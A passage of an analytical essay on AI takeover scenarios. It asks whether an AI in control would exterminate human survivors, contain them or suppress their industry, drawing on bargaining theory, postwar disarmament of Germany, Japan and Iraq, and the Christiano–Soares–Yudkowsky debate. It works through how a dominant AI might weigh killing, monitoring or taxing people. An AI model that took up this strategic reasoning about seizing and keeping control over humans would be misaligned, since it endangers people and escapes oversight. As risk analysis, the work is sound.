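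Powell describes a similar result for two states bargaining over territory. In the model he discusses, they don't fight as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Conceding a strategic mountain pass can lead to war because whoever gains it suddenly becomes much stronger. If fighting would destroy 20% of everything, that shift in power has to be at least 25 percentage points to guarantee a war. For survivors, a stock of working AI chips might have the same effect as the pass, while an ordinary farm or hospital wouldn't.

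Fearon adds that a rising state may want to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. Survivors could hand over their AI chips and accept inspections if they were allowed to keep everything else. The AI would then get the benefits of containment with the survivors' cooperation, though it would still have to check for cheating.

Surprise attacks can also make peace unstable. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In Powell's version, with war again destroying 20% of everything, no peace agreement is stable if striking first rather than second improves a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. An AI with only a few vulnerable data centres could be in this position. Once it had enough copies elsewhere, human survivors would gain very little from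 a surprise attack, so the AI would have less reason to attack them first.

### The price of staying on guard

Powell also gives a reason for war that doesn't depend on any change in power. A country may have to spend so much on deterring an enemy, year after year, that a war would be cheaper. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

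Soares makes a similar point in his footnote about watching people. He says they would try to defeat any system that monitored them, and asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it. Guarding against them forever could take more resources than almost any war.

An AI that wanted to avoid guarding against humans forever would have a reason to exterminate them, but not to suppress all rebuilding. Suppression would require it to keep looking for hidden workshops for as long as people existed.

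### When people and AIs are closely matched

The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the same theory to AIs whose power is roughly equal to humanity's. He concludes that war would be relatively likely, for three reasons:

- People and AIs might disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure and the two sides would have no past wars to learn from.
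- AI abilities might grow suddenly, so neither side could trust a bargain to last.
- The two sides might lack obvious limits on fighting, such as sparing each other's cities. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres may be inside human ones.

After a takeover, survivors might still not know how strong the AI was, and could launch a hopeless attack because they thought they would win. Containment would also need obvious limits. Both sides could recognise a rule against advanced chips, but a rule against "anything dangerous" would invite arguments about every new factory.

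Goldstein doesn't extend his conclusion to AIs that are dramatically stronger than people. He compares such a conflict to a person stepping on an anthill. The stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting, so a theory about weighing the losses from war no longer applies. His forecast is therefore mainly about the struggle for control and perhaps the period just after it. He also quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that the preventive motive is much weaker when the rising side has limited room to grow and probably won't overtake the leader. Survivors competing with an AI that doubled every year would fit that description.

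### Christiano's estimate

In a reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being "seriously inconvenienced" by humanity. He considers the security such a civilisation would gain by killing people negligible.

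Christiano doesn't show how he got these numbers, but we can check them roughly. A trillionth of the sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nineteen times what humanity uses now, and would be enough to watch every person on Earth very closely. Another commenter suggested that several superintelligent AI police for each person needn't use much more energy than the person's own body, which uses about 100 watts. At 100 watts each, policing eight billion people would take 0.8 terawatts, far less than the 380 available.

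Christiano's estimate of a trillionth is believable only for an AI that has far more energy than humanity uses today. Humanity uses 20 terawatts, and a trillionth of that is 20 watts, enough for a couple of light bulbs. An AI with 20 terawatts might still be able to guard itself with a small fraction of its resources, but the fraction would be much larger than a trillionth.

Even if he is right, a completely indifferent AI might still kill everyone. In the inequality from the start, *c* < *d* × *L*, suppose *L* is everything the AI has and *d* is one in a billion. The AI would then benefit from using up to a billionth of its resources to remove the remaining danger, and killing everyone might take less than that.

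Christiano argues that with so little at stake on either side, a very slight preference for or against people would matter more than the danger. His argument also weakens the case for banning all industry. If the AI can keep the danger below one in a billion while allowing industry, a total ban can reduce it by no more than that. A ban would therefore be worthwhile only if the AI lost almost nothing by closing the factories.

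Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, and thinks he and Christiano disagree about how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. If Soares is right, an AI might become secure very soon after a takeover. But his view also makes a rival AI more worrying, because a second superintelligence might rise quickly too. The rival would still be at a disadvantage, because it would have to gain power while being watched by an AI already in control, and the first AI rose when nobody was in charge.

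### Before and after the AI is secure

Christiano makes exceptions for weak AIs and for AIs at war with one another. A weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill them because it had no other way to be sure they were harmless. An AI fighting an equal might need to seize people's resources because growing a few days faster could help it win. Neither would have much reason to do these things once it was secure.

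An AI would not be secure as soon as it took control. It might still depend on data centres whose locations thousands of people know, and on engineers who could sabotage those centres. It might not have found every nuclear weapon or AI chip, and another AI might still be running somewhere. Until it had dealt with these problems, it would be in something close to a war, even without any fighting.

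A secure AI would have its own factories, copies of itself that survivors couldn't reach, and no rival of similar strength. Its industrial lead would grow while the survivors' salvaged chips wore out, so the danger would usually be greatest in the first decade or so and then fall.

The AI might not know exactly when it had become secure. It couldn't learn from experience that its risk was below one in a billion, and a cautious AI might keep its wartime rules for much longer than it needed them. A ban imposed in the first year could last for centuries because lifting it looked slightly riskier than leaving it in place. This is perhaps the most plausible way for the danger to lead to blanket suppression. But an AI that needed human power stations in that first year would not have imposed such a ban.

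## What happened when victors tried to stop an enemy rebuilding

Several times in the last century, the victors in a war limited what the defeated country could make, to stop it from recovering and fighting again. Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991 faced narrow bans on particular weapons and the means of making them, which were a form of containment. Germany and Japan after 1945 faced broad bans on large parts of industry. These were closer to blanket suppression, though they didn't go nearly that far.

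### Germany after 1919

When the First World War ended, the German army had lost but was still orderly, and the factories of the Ruhr, the country's main industrial region, were intact. The Treaty of Versailles left most civilian industry alone, but it limited the army to 100,000 volunteers, abolished the General Staff that planned Germany's wars, and banned tanks, submarines, poison gas and military aircraft. Only factories that the Allies approved could make the weapons it still allowed.

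*From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) describes how the Allies enforced these terms. Their inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany at any time. About 400 officers and 1,000 other staff carried out 33,381 inspections. The Allies paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of any hidden weapons they revealed. The inspectors claimed to have received 20 million tip-offs, which is hard to believe in a country of about 60 million people. In 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr if Germany kept stalling, and disarmament sped up. By the spring of 1922, Germany had destroyed almost six million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and over 13,000 aircraft.

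Germany paid for the inspections, but sources differ on the amount. The accounts for the army, navy and air commissions in the State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* add up to about 29 million gold marks. Tanner gives more than 38 million by 1924, while Time's *Momentous Transition* puts the total at $15 million, or about 63 million marks. Even the highest figure is about one two-thousandth of the 132 billion gold marks the Allies demanded in reparations.

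The inspectors started late, after the German army had sent most of its soldiers home and disposed of many weapons, so nobody could say how many there had been. In one factory in Saxony, inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels. According to TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*, the German government insisted that its flamethrowers were for controlling insects and its range finders for measuring the height of clouds. The army kept planning in secret. In the Soviet Union, it developed banned weapons (tanks at Kazan and poison gas at Saratov) and trained pilots at Lipetsk. Marshal Foch, the Allied commander, had wanted the treaty to control Germany's military spending, but the final terms didn't, and Germany invested heavily in military research.

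The inspections ended mainly because the Allies disagreed about the purpose of inspecting. France wanted to keep Germany weak, while Britain wanted to restore its normal relations with its neighbours. In 1923 the Allies changed the commission's voting rule from a majority to unanimity, which gave the British a veto, and inspections slowed. That year France and Belgium also occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations, and German passive resistance stopped most inspections for almost two years. When they resumed, inspectors made more than 2,000 visits and found that Germany had met 95% of the terms. The commission left in January 1927, after relations had improved, even though a newspaper had recently revealed that the German army was making aircraft and poison gas in the Soviet Union.

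By the early 1930s Germany was rearming more or less openly, but the limits had largely worked while the Allies enforced them. Tanner judges that even if Germany had called up everyone it had trained illegally, it would have had fewer soldiers than France's active army alone, and no heavy weapons. He considers the secret research more serious, because it kept German weapon designs up to date. Germany also still had its civilian industry, which the Allies estimated in 1924 could produce arms at wartime levels within about a year.

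### Germany after 1945

The victors of the Second World War wanted to prevent Germany from rearming again. In 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the American treasury secretary, proposed eliminating Germany's heavy industry as well as its arms factories. The Allies never adopted his plan in full, but it influenced what they did. In March 1946 the four occupying powers agreed on a "level of industry" plan that limited what Germany could produce. Time reported a ceiling on steel of 5.8 million tons a year, about a quarter of the prewar level. This was a compromise, since the Soviet Union had wanted 3 million and Britain 12 million.

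Enforcement was simple in principle because Allied troops occupied the whole country and Allied officials governed it. The Allies could close a steelworks or ship its machinery abroad, and a steelworks is hard to hide. German industry was also in such poor condition that it would have struggled to reach the ceiling, so Germans probably had little reason to evade it.

Disarming German industry was difficult because the Allies also had to keep Germans alive. *United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Secretary of State* (Murphy, 1945), sent in September 1945, relayed the findings of a report on this problem. The Allies wanted to disarm German industry, leave Germans with a minimum standard of living, and make Germany pay for its own occupation. Germany had lost territory and was taking in people expelled from elsewhere, and the report called the combination of aims "insoluble".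 In March 1947, former American president Herbert Hoover wrote that Germany couldn't become a "pastoral state" unless the Allies were to "exterminate or move 25,000,000 people out of it" (quoted in Fandom's *Morgenthau Plan*).

Hoover assumed that nobody would do that. An indifferent AI could solve the problem by dropping the minimum standard of living, and after a destructive takeover there might be few enough people left to feed by farming without industry. So Hoover's objection was a good reason for the Allies to give up their plan, but it wouldn't necessarily deter an AI.

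The 1946 ceiling lasted 17 months. In August 1947 the United States and Britain agreed to let their two zones produce much more. GHDI's *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947) gives the official aim as overcoming the economic crisis and allowing the zones a separate economic life within Germany and Europe. Time's *The Road Back* puts the new ceiling at 10.7 million tons of steel for the two zones alone, nearly twice the old limit for the whole country. Experts thought reaching it would take until 1951, even with good luck. The two governments wanted western Germany to pay for itself and supply coal and machinery to the rest of Europe.

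Tanner writes that the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 convinced Western leaders to rearm West Germany, but under controls on particular weapons. Those controls lasted from 1954 to 1986, decades after the Allies had stopped trying to limit steel. The controls were mainly political, and West Germany was by then an ally, so their duration doesn't show that a hostile country would have accepted them.

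### Japan after 1945

In November 1945, American army engineers took apart Japan's four cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for research. *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan* (Low, 2006) traces the order to the office of General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project. Groves had asked a member of his staff to "secure" the cyclotrons, and somebody apparently took this as an order to destroy them. The physicist Yoshio Nishina had recently asked to use one for biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. The occupation authorities had first agreed, then consulted Washington and changed their minds. At Osaka University, soldiers mistook another piece of equipment for a cyclotron.

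The Evening Post's *Ordered from Above* (1945) reported that the Japanese were apparently forbidden to do research on any equipment "dealing with war". Scientists at Oak Ridge, an American atomic research centre, were furious. Time quoted them calling the destruction of Japanese research equipment a "crime against mankind" and saying that anyone who couldn't tell a research machine from a naval gun shouldn't be in authority. The occupation authorities were embarrassed, and in January 1946 they brought in two physicists who could understand what Japanese scientists were doing.

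The ban on atomic research continued, and the authorities watched people who knew about the subject, but they couldn't remove what those people knew. Japanese physicists turned to theory, which needed little equipment. Sin-itiro Tomonaga, who later won a Nobel Prize for wartime work, held a weekly seminar for about thirty young researchers in a damaged university building. In 1951 the American physicist Ernest Lawrence persuaded the occupation authorities to allow a new cyclotron, which he knew would be fairly cheap because a spare magnet had survived. Japanese physicists finished the machine in 1952.

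The limits on industry went much further. In *Statement by Ambassador Edwin W. Pauley*, Pauley (1945), President Truman's envoy on reparations, proposed cutting Japan's steel capacity from over 11 million tons a year to 2.5 million, slightly more than Japan produced in 1930. He also wanted to remove half of the coal-fired power stations, all the equipment in ball-bearing and aircraft factories, and 350,000 to 400,000 machine tools. Pauley insisted that this wouldn't deindustrialise Japan, because its wartime governments had built far more industry than civilians had been allowed to benefit from. Truman (1945) approved the report two weeks later in *Memorandum by President Truman to the Secretary of State*.

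The United States never carried out most of this plan. By September 1947, a War Department committee was recommending the removal of only a small percentage of the plants Pauley had listed, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *U.S. Proposal for Less Reparations Demands on Japan* (1947). In October 1948 the United States adopted a policy of a non-punitive peace and an economically independent Japan (National Diet Library, *Recommendations with Respect to U.S. Policy toward Japan*), and the following May it ended the removals altogether. One reason, according to a United States Embassy note to Australia (1949), was that American taxpayers were covering Japan's deficits and so would ultimately pay for any machinery that other countries took.

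Some of the other victors objected. In *Makin to Department of External Affairs*, the Australian diplomat Makin complained that the Americans were bypassing the commission in which the victors were supposed to decide policy together. In September 1949 the Soviet representative warned that the limits on Japan's war-supporting industries would expire on 1 October and proposed extending or replacing them. The commission postponed the matter, according to the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Acting Political Adviser in Japan* (1949).

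The American note is the clearest case of a victor considering both conclusions of the rebuilding argument. The United States still accepted the weak conclusion, that Japan must never regain the capacity to make war, but it rejected the strong one, holding that this goal required no limit on industry for peaceful purposes.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations (UN) required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The inspectors in Germany had supervised while Germans destroyed their own weapons, but in Iraq, as Tanner points out, the UN inspectors carried out the disarmament themselves. The UN also kept up the trade embargo it had imposed in 1990, which limited what Iraq could import and made ordinary Iraqis much poorer.

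Saddam Hussein at first tried to hide Iraq's whole nuclear programme, according to SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group*. In both Iraq and Germany, inspectors relied heavily on information from governments that didn't always agree, which Keiger argues was a crucial weakness in *Limiting arms, enforcing limits*. Each country could defy the inspectors and challenge their impartiality while exploiting disputes among the victors. Neither inspection system lasted much more than seven years. The UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and didn't return until late 2002, a few months before the United States and its allies invaded.

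The invasion was partly about weapons that Iraq no longer had. Charles Duelfer, who led the survey group that searched for them, concluded that in March 2003 Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons and wasn't trying to restart its nuclear programme, RFE/RL reported. In testimony quoted by The Washington Times (2004), he said that the time Iraq would have needed to build a nuclear weapon had tended to grow throughout the sanctions. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* reports that Saddam had nevertheless kept the scientists and meant to start again when he could, although *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of Duelfer's report, notes that there was no written plan for doing so.

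The restrictions on Iraq had largely worked, but the United States couldn't be sure of that. It had few sources inside the country, as PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004) explains. The resulting war cost far more than the inspections.

It's also hard to say how much of the success was due to the inspections. The embargo made nearly everything harder to build, so Iraq is not a pure test of a narrow ban.

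### Broad and narrow bans compared

| Case | Main limits | Enforcement | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany after 1919 | Army size, heavy weapons, aircraft, submarines | Inspectors and threats of occupation | Allies withdrew the inspectors after about seven years; Germany later rearmed |
| Germany after 1945 | Steel and other heavy industry | Full occupation | Western powers began raising the limits after 17 months |
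| Japan after 1945 | Surplus industry; atomic research | Full occupation | United States ended removals in 1949 and allowed a new cyclotron in 1951 |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; longer-range missiles | Inspectors and a trade embargo | Inspectors left in 1998; invasion followed in 2003 |

The broad bans ended because the victors stopped wanting them, not because the Germans and Japanese defeated them by hiding steelworks. The victors needed German coal and machinery, wanted allies against the Soviet Union, and were tired of paying to support countries that they were preventing from supporting themselves. These cases therefore show why human victors gave up on suppressing industry, but they provide very little evidence about whether a determined victor could have succeeded.

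The narrow bans give better evidence about enforcement, because Germany and Iraq both tried to evade them. Inspectors with cars, typewriters and paid informers got rid of most of Germany's weapons. After twelve years of pressure, Iraq had no banned chemical or biological weapons left. Neither result was permanent or complete, but both suggest a victor can stop a country from building particular weapons without closing its ordinary factories.

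Narrow bans can also collapse when the victor wants an ally. Whether the enforcing country still wants a ban may matter more than what the ban covers. After the Second World War, peace treaties limited the armed forces of Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, but the Soviet Union had them break the limits to prepare for a possible war with Yugoslavia. The Western powers revised Italy's peace treaty to let it rearm.

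The strong conclusion requires an extra reason to ban harmless industry along with dangerous industry, and the German case offers some support for one. The treaty didn't define war material clearly, so inspectors had to rule case by case on items such as sporting rifles. Germany's civilian factories would also have let it return to wartime production within a year, though a new chip industry would normally give an AI far more warning than that.

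### Which failures would carry over to an AI

The victors abandoned the broad bans mainly because they wanted what the losers could produce. A self-sufficient AI might not need anything humans produce, though "Reasons to leave human industry alone" covers what else it might gain. It might also not have to support the people it defeated. The United States paid to feed Japan because it wasn't willing to let people starve, but an AI indifferent to starvation wouldn't have to send anything.

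Divisions among the victors would be a problem only if several AIs shared power. Germany's most successful evasion depended on the Soviet Union, a large country outside the Allies' control that wanted German technology. Survivors would have no such country to turn to if one AI controlled the whole planet. If several AIs were in charge, one could cheat on a shared ban by helping survivors, as the Soviet Union helped Germany, or use a veto to slow inspections, as Britain did.

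Human victors also changed their minds when their governments or voters did. Tanner traces the decision to disarm Germany largely to British electoral politics, since Lloyd George had promised to end conscription and could bring troops home sooner if Germany had no army to fight. Then the American Senate refused to ratify the treaty, so the United States sent no inspectors. An AI would have no elections, so its aims wouldn't change every few years with a new government, though they might still drift over centuries.

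In 1920, the Allies had roughly one inspector or assistant for every 40,000 Germans. An AI with enough machines could watch people far more closely, so a similar shortage would matter mainly in the first years after a takeover. "Comparing the five policies by cost and risk" covers what closer monitoring would take.

Poor information is the failure most likely to recur under an AI. An AI that had taken control during a messy war might have no reliable count of the world's AI chips, just as the Allies never had one of German rifles. Survivors would have reason to lie about what they had, and searching more carefully can't prove that nothing is hidden. But according to a 1944 study cited by TribLive, the Allies could have overcome German concealment only by "a complete and prolonged military occupation". An AI in control would have something very like that, and wouldn't have to end it.

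Bad information can lead to a harsher ban. The United States invaded Iraq partly because it couldn't confirm that Iraq had complied. An AI that couldn't confirm that a city had no hidden chips might shut down the city's electricity, even if the city had none. This is a more plausible reason for an AI to suppress all technology than fear of tractors. Whether it did so would depend on how much it would lose by being wrong and whether people could prove that they were keeping the rules.

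Confiscating equipment doesn't remove people's knowledge. German engineers, Japanese physicists and Iraqi scientists all kept theirs, and the first two groups used it as soon as they had the chance. An AI would have the same problem for at least a generation. None of these victors kept up a ban on a hostile country long enough to show whether such knowledge dies out.

Finally, the bans caused resentment. German leaders felt defenceless against their neighbours, and Tanner thinks this gave them a reason to rearm in secret and outweighed any security the limits had provided. Survivors of an AI takeover would have far more to resent, so they would be keener to cheat. But German resentment harmed the Allies mainly because the Allies left, so the survivors' resentment would be less dangerous to an AI that stayed.

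### Reasons to doubt the comparison

There are only four cases, and in all of them the victors cared at least somewhat about the loser's economy. Pauley wanted Japan to become stable and democratic as well as harmless. Britain hoped to see Germany in the League of Nations. The rebuilding argument is about a victor with no such hopes, and we can't tell from these cases what that victor would have done.

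The defeated countries also differed from the survivors of a takeover in that each had a government the victors could threaten or bargain with. The threat to occupy the Ruhr worked in 1921 because the German government could order its army to hand over its guns. Scattered groups of survivors might have nobody who could agree to terms for all of them. They would be harder to negotiate with than Germany was, but they would also find it much harder to build anything dangerous.

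Another problem is that these cases follow incomplete victories. Tanner notes that formal limits on a defeated country's arms are surprisingly rare. Victors usually don't need them, because the war has already destroyed the loser's weapons or because they absorb the loser or occupy all its territory. Victors need inspectors when they have stopped short of that, as the Allies did in 1918 and the Americans did in 1991. An AI that held effectively all power on Earth would have won more completely than the victors in either case.

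An AI in control may therefore most resemble conquerors who never negotiated limits. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and sold the survivors into slavery. Sparta subjugated the helots, who farmed its land, for centuries and constantly feared they would revolt. These examples are much less encouraging than postwar Germany or Japan. But Sparta couldn't have fed itself without the helots, so it had a reason to keep them alive and working that a self-sufficient AI might lack.

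## Reasons to leave human industry alone

Sparta and the Western Allies both wanted what the people they had defeated could produce. An AI in control might let survivors run factories because it also wanted their output, or because it cared slightly about people. Either reason increases *c*, the AI's total loss from stopping the survivors, making suppression less attractive.

### An AI that lives off human output

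In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks how a superintelligence would treat people if it gave no weight to their welfare but wanted something they produced. In his running example, the AI wants to make paperclips and people own the zinc it needs. He considers four situations, each with people in a weaker position than the last.

In the mildest case, people can still punish the AI, for instance by limiting its electricity. Suppose a theft of zinc would do them 80 units of harm, and punishing the AI would do them 30. Their threat to punish it is believable, so the AI buys the zinc. If punishing the AI would do them 100 units of harm, they would put up with the theft, and the AI would steal. Survivors couldn't punish an AI that held effectively all power, so this case doesn't help them.

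In the second situation, the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, and people can move their production to a rival's territory. They would leave for good if the AI took everything they produced, so a patient AI takes only part of it to keep them there. After a takeover, this would protect people only if several AIs shared power and hadn't agreed to send back those who left.

In the third, one AI rules everyone and there is nowhere to go. The AI still has to decide how much to leave people, because those who lose everything have little reason to make more. Let *S* be what it gets by plundering everything this year, *s* what it can then take in each later year, and *T* what it could collect every year as a tax. With the annual discount factor *γ* from before, plundering is worth *S* + *γs*/(1 − *γ*) and taxing is worth *T*/(1 − *γ*). So the AI taxes when

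*γ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, it taxes when *γ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be much more patient than that, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He thinks it might also bind itself to a fixed tax, since people won't build a power station if they expect to lose it.

In the bleakest case, the AI has no long-term stake in people and gets only one chance to take anything. It would steal any zinc people stockpiled, so they make only enough for themselves, and the AI has to pay in advance for more. It does this when *γE* ≥ *I*, where *E* is the value of the zinc it would buy, *I* is what it could get by ignoring people, and *γ* now discounts for the wait for delivery. If *E* is 25 and *I* is 20, *γ* has to be at least 0.8. Thompson adapts this case from a model of trade with bandits in precolonial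 west central Africa.

The last result is the least convincing. Thompson assumes that the AI gains more from buying zinc than from robbing people who have very little, but he assumes the opposite in the previous two cases. Under that earlier assumption, the AI would rob the subsistence farmers and never pay anyone. An AI in control might also be able to force people to work, so refusing to produce would be a weak threat.

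The third case is the most relevant to survivors. Thompson doesn't consider whether their industry could threaten the AI, but we can add that risk. An AI that reduced people to hand farming would collect perhaps 10 a year in tax instead of 40, so a total ban would be worthwhile only if it prevented an expected loss of more than 30 a year. If banning only advanced chips reduced the tax from 40 to 38, the AI could get most of the safety while giving up 2 a year.

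An AI's patience affects its reasons both for and against leaving human industry alone. An impatient AI has little reason to fear what survivors might build in fifty years, but it also has little reason to leave them any equipment. Thompson warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could backfire for this reason. A patient AI has more reason both to worry about a distant threat and to want the tax.

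None of this guarantees people a good life. Thompson accepts that his patient ruler could be a slave-owner, though he expects it to provide food, healthcare and education where these would raise output. So an AI that wanted human output might keep industry running but deny workers their freedom.

### When machines could use the resources better

Soares argues against hopes of this kind in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He writes that a capable enough AI will take people apart once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner or a drone that works without pay. People keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and the number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented.

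Thompson's AI can't replace people, so we need to add that option too. Suppose it could spend 500 now to clear away the survivors and their factories, and its own machines would produce 100 a year on the same land, starting next year. The table shows the total value of each choice.

| Annual discount factor | Plunder | Tax | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −400 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 200 | −100 |
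| 0.95 | 290 | 800 | 1,400 |

The least patient AI plunders human industry, a more patient one taxes it, and the most patient one replaces people. Patience makes an AI less inclined to plunder, but more willing to invest in a replacement that takes years to become worthwhile. The result would change if machines were only slightly more productive than people, or if the AI had plenty of empty land to build on first, though an industry that doubled every year would soon fill that land.

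Thompson argues in a footnote that people would stay useful because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might make zinc faster than people, but it might have something better to do, such as designing spacecraft.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, imagines two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the efficient country needs 26 hours of labour and the inefficient one needs 50. If the efficient country makes extra buns and trades them for hot dogs, they need 25 and 45 hours. Both gain, but the calculation assumes that both populations will go on existing. It leaves out the land and sunlight that keep the workers alive, and Yudkowsky argues that the stronger side may gain more by taking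 those.

Crops typically store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while a solar panel turns about 20% into electricity. A field that feeds a worker could therefore supply machines with many times more energy than it gives the worker, who would have to be very productive to make up for the difference.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that the theory promises mutual benefit only if each side can refuse to trade and live on its own. If England's ruler conquered Portugal, he would still benefit from having the Portuguese make whatever they were relatively best at, but he would decide whether they gained anything. Horses could never refuse. Comparative advantage could thus give an AI a reason to keep human workshops running, but not to pay the people in them.

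The strong may sometimes trade with the weak. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) thinks it is broadly wrong to say that people don't trade with ants because ants have nothing of value and people could simply take anything they did have. Nobody can explain a job to an ant, whereas human survivors could follow instructions and might already know how to run a power station. Those abilities would be most valuable to an AI that still needed human labour.

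That value would probably disappear later. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website for their book about the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point to chess, where a person working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone. Even if a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds that differed more from one another than people do and used less energy.

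Thompson concedes that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to take anything from people. He still worries that its pollution might harm them, and suggests that they could pay it to pollute less. But it's hard to see what they would pay with if the AI didn't want anything they could make.

The prospect of gaining from human industry is therefore a good reason to expect an AI to tolerate it in the early years, but a poor reason later. This reason could hold for longer if the AI grew slowly, because taxing existing factories might then be worth more than replacing them.

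### Why an AI might care slightly about people

Christiano's view that a slight preference about people could matter more than the danger depends on AIs having such preferences, and he thinks many would. In his reply to Soares, he points out that people would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on many things, including protecting strangers they mostly don't care about, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they don't believe in. A trillionth of humanity's resources would be about $100 a year.

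Christiano also expects an AI's preferences to be messy. It could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it in many ways, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that rules them all out. Elsewhere he adds that developers train AIs to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward the AIs for seeming kind. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI wouldn't care about people at all, but the other 50% includes both liking and disliking them, and an AI that slightly disliked people would be no help.

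Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. His notes for Redwood Research also give perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, meaning more than one part in a thousand. If the 30% is part of the 85%, the chance of only a small motive is 55%.

The size of an AI's motive to spare humans matters because Greenblatt doesn't expect a tiny motive to prevent many of the deaths that help an AI take or keep power, though a large one might. Fear of a rival AI is a worry about keeping power, so slight concern for humans probably wouldn't restrain an AI that felt seriously threatened. That concern would matter much more once the danger was close to zero.

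Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that this sort of caring would do people any good. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, and guess that AIs mostly won't pick up preferences from whatever their training data happens to mention. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares allows that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but he expects it to prefer an improved imitation, an outcome he counts as killing us. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and might change nature a great deal in the process.

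The dispute is more about what an AI would care about than whether it would care. Christiano's examples show that minds can have many weak preferences, but some of the examples also support Soares's view. For instance, people who love dogs have bred them into shapes very different from a wolf's.

### Why a low price isn't enough

Yudkowsky argues that the Earth won't be safe just because the solar system is so large. An AI that enclosed the sun could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only about 0.000000045% of the sunlight. He compares expecting it to do so to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but won't give you.

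Several readers objected to the choice of billionaire, because Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity. Another pointed out that giving everyone on Earth $77 would cost more than $600 billion and use up his fortune, whereas an AI would need to spare only one Earth. Another wrote an imaginary speech by a future AI called GPT-100, which argues that if it gave humans a planet, GPT-99 and GPT-98 would want one too. It adds that humans made little effort to preserve chimpanzees, and that it could learn what it wanted to know from a simulation of 1999 anyway.

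Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't want to do something just because it takes few resources. He says that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one, and that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants one. This doesn't contradict Christiano, who assumes the AI has a small wish and says that a small wish is enough when acting on it takes few resources.

One commenter raised a better objection to Christiano, that an AI may care about people a little but not enough to keep them alive. An AI willing to spend one dollar on your survival would let you die if your shelter cost two. The section "Comparing the five policies by cost and risk" covers what an AI would give up by sparing people.

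### Payment from outside

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt's possible sources of reward include aliens the AI might meet later and beings it could never meet or talk to. In the second case, each side would work out what the other wanted and act on the expectation that the other was doing the same, which philosophers call acausal trade. An AI might also suspect that it was in a simulation built to test how it treated people. Christiano suggests that people could run such simulations and reward the AIs that behaved kindly.

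The commenter who put the chance of any concern at 10–15% attributed about 1% to the AI's own training and 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches of reality who had controlled their AI. Most of the rest, 5–10%, came from dealings with aliens. Even that seemed doubtful, because the aliens would have to want these particular people to exist, not just a trillion happy beings of some other kind.

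Some readers of Yudkowsky's article thought reputation might matter too. An AI that destroyed its own creators to save a tiny amount of resources might look like an untrustworthy partner to other superintelligences. Others replied that a powerful AI might see humans as no more able to make agreements than rocks, so killing them wouldn't break one. Another objection was that more beings would have to offer something for human survival than for human extinction, and enough of them to make sparing humans worthwhile.

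The prospect of payment from outsiders gives an AI even less reason to leave human industry alone than to keep humans alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, which wouldn't require human industry to continue. A buyer who wanted a free human society would have to ask for one.

### What survival suggests about the AI

If some people have survived a takeover, their survival is evidence about the AI. Greenblatt thinks an AI that cared would spare people from its industrial expansion about 80% of the time. An AI that didn't care would rarely do so. The table shows how likely it is that the AI cares at least slightly, given that people have survived, if an uncaring AI would leave survivors in 2% or in 20% of cases. (Those two percentages are only illustrations.)

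| Chance beforehand that the AI cares | Survivors in 2% of uncaring cases | Survivors in 20% of uncaring cases |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Over 99% | 96% |
| 10% | 82% | 31% |

Even someone who starts out thinking that only one AI in ten would care about people should therefore expect such concern to be fairly common among AIs that leave survivors. This would not hold if uncaring AIs often left people alive by accident, which is where the rebuilding argument works best.

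### Survival, comfort and freedom

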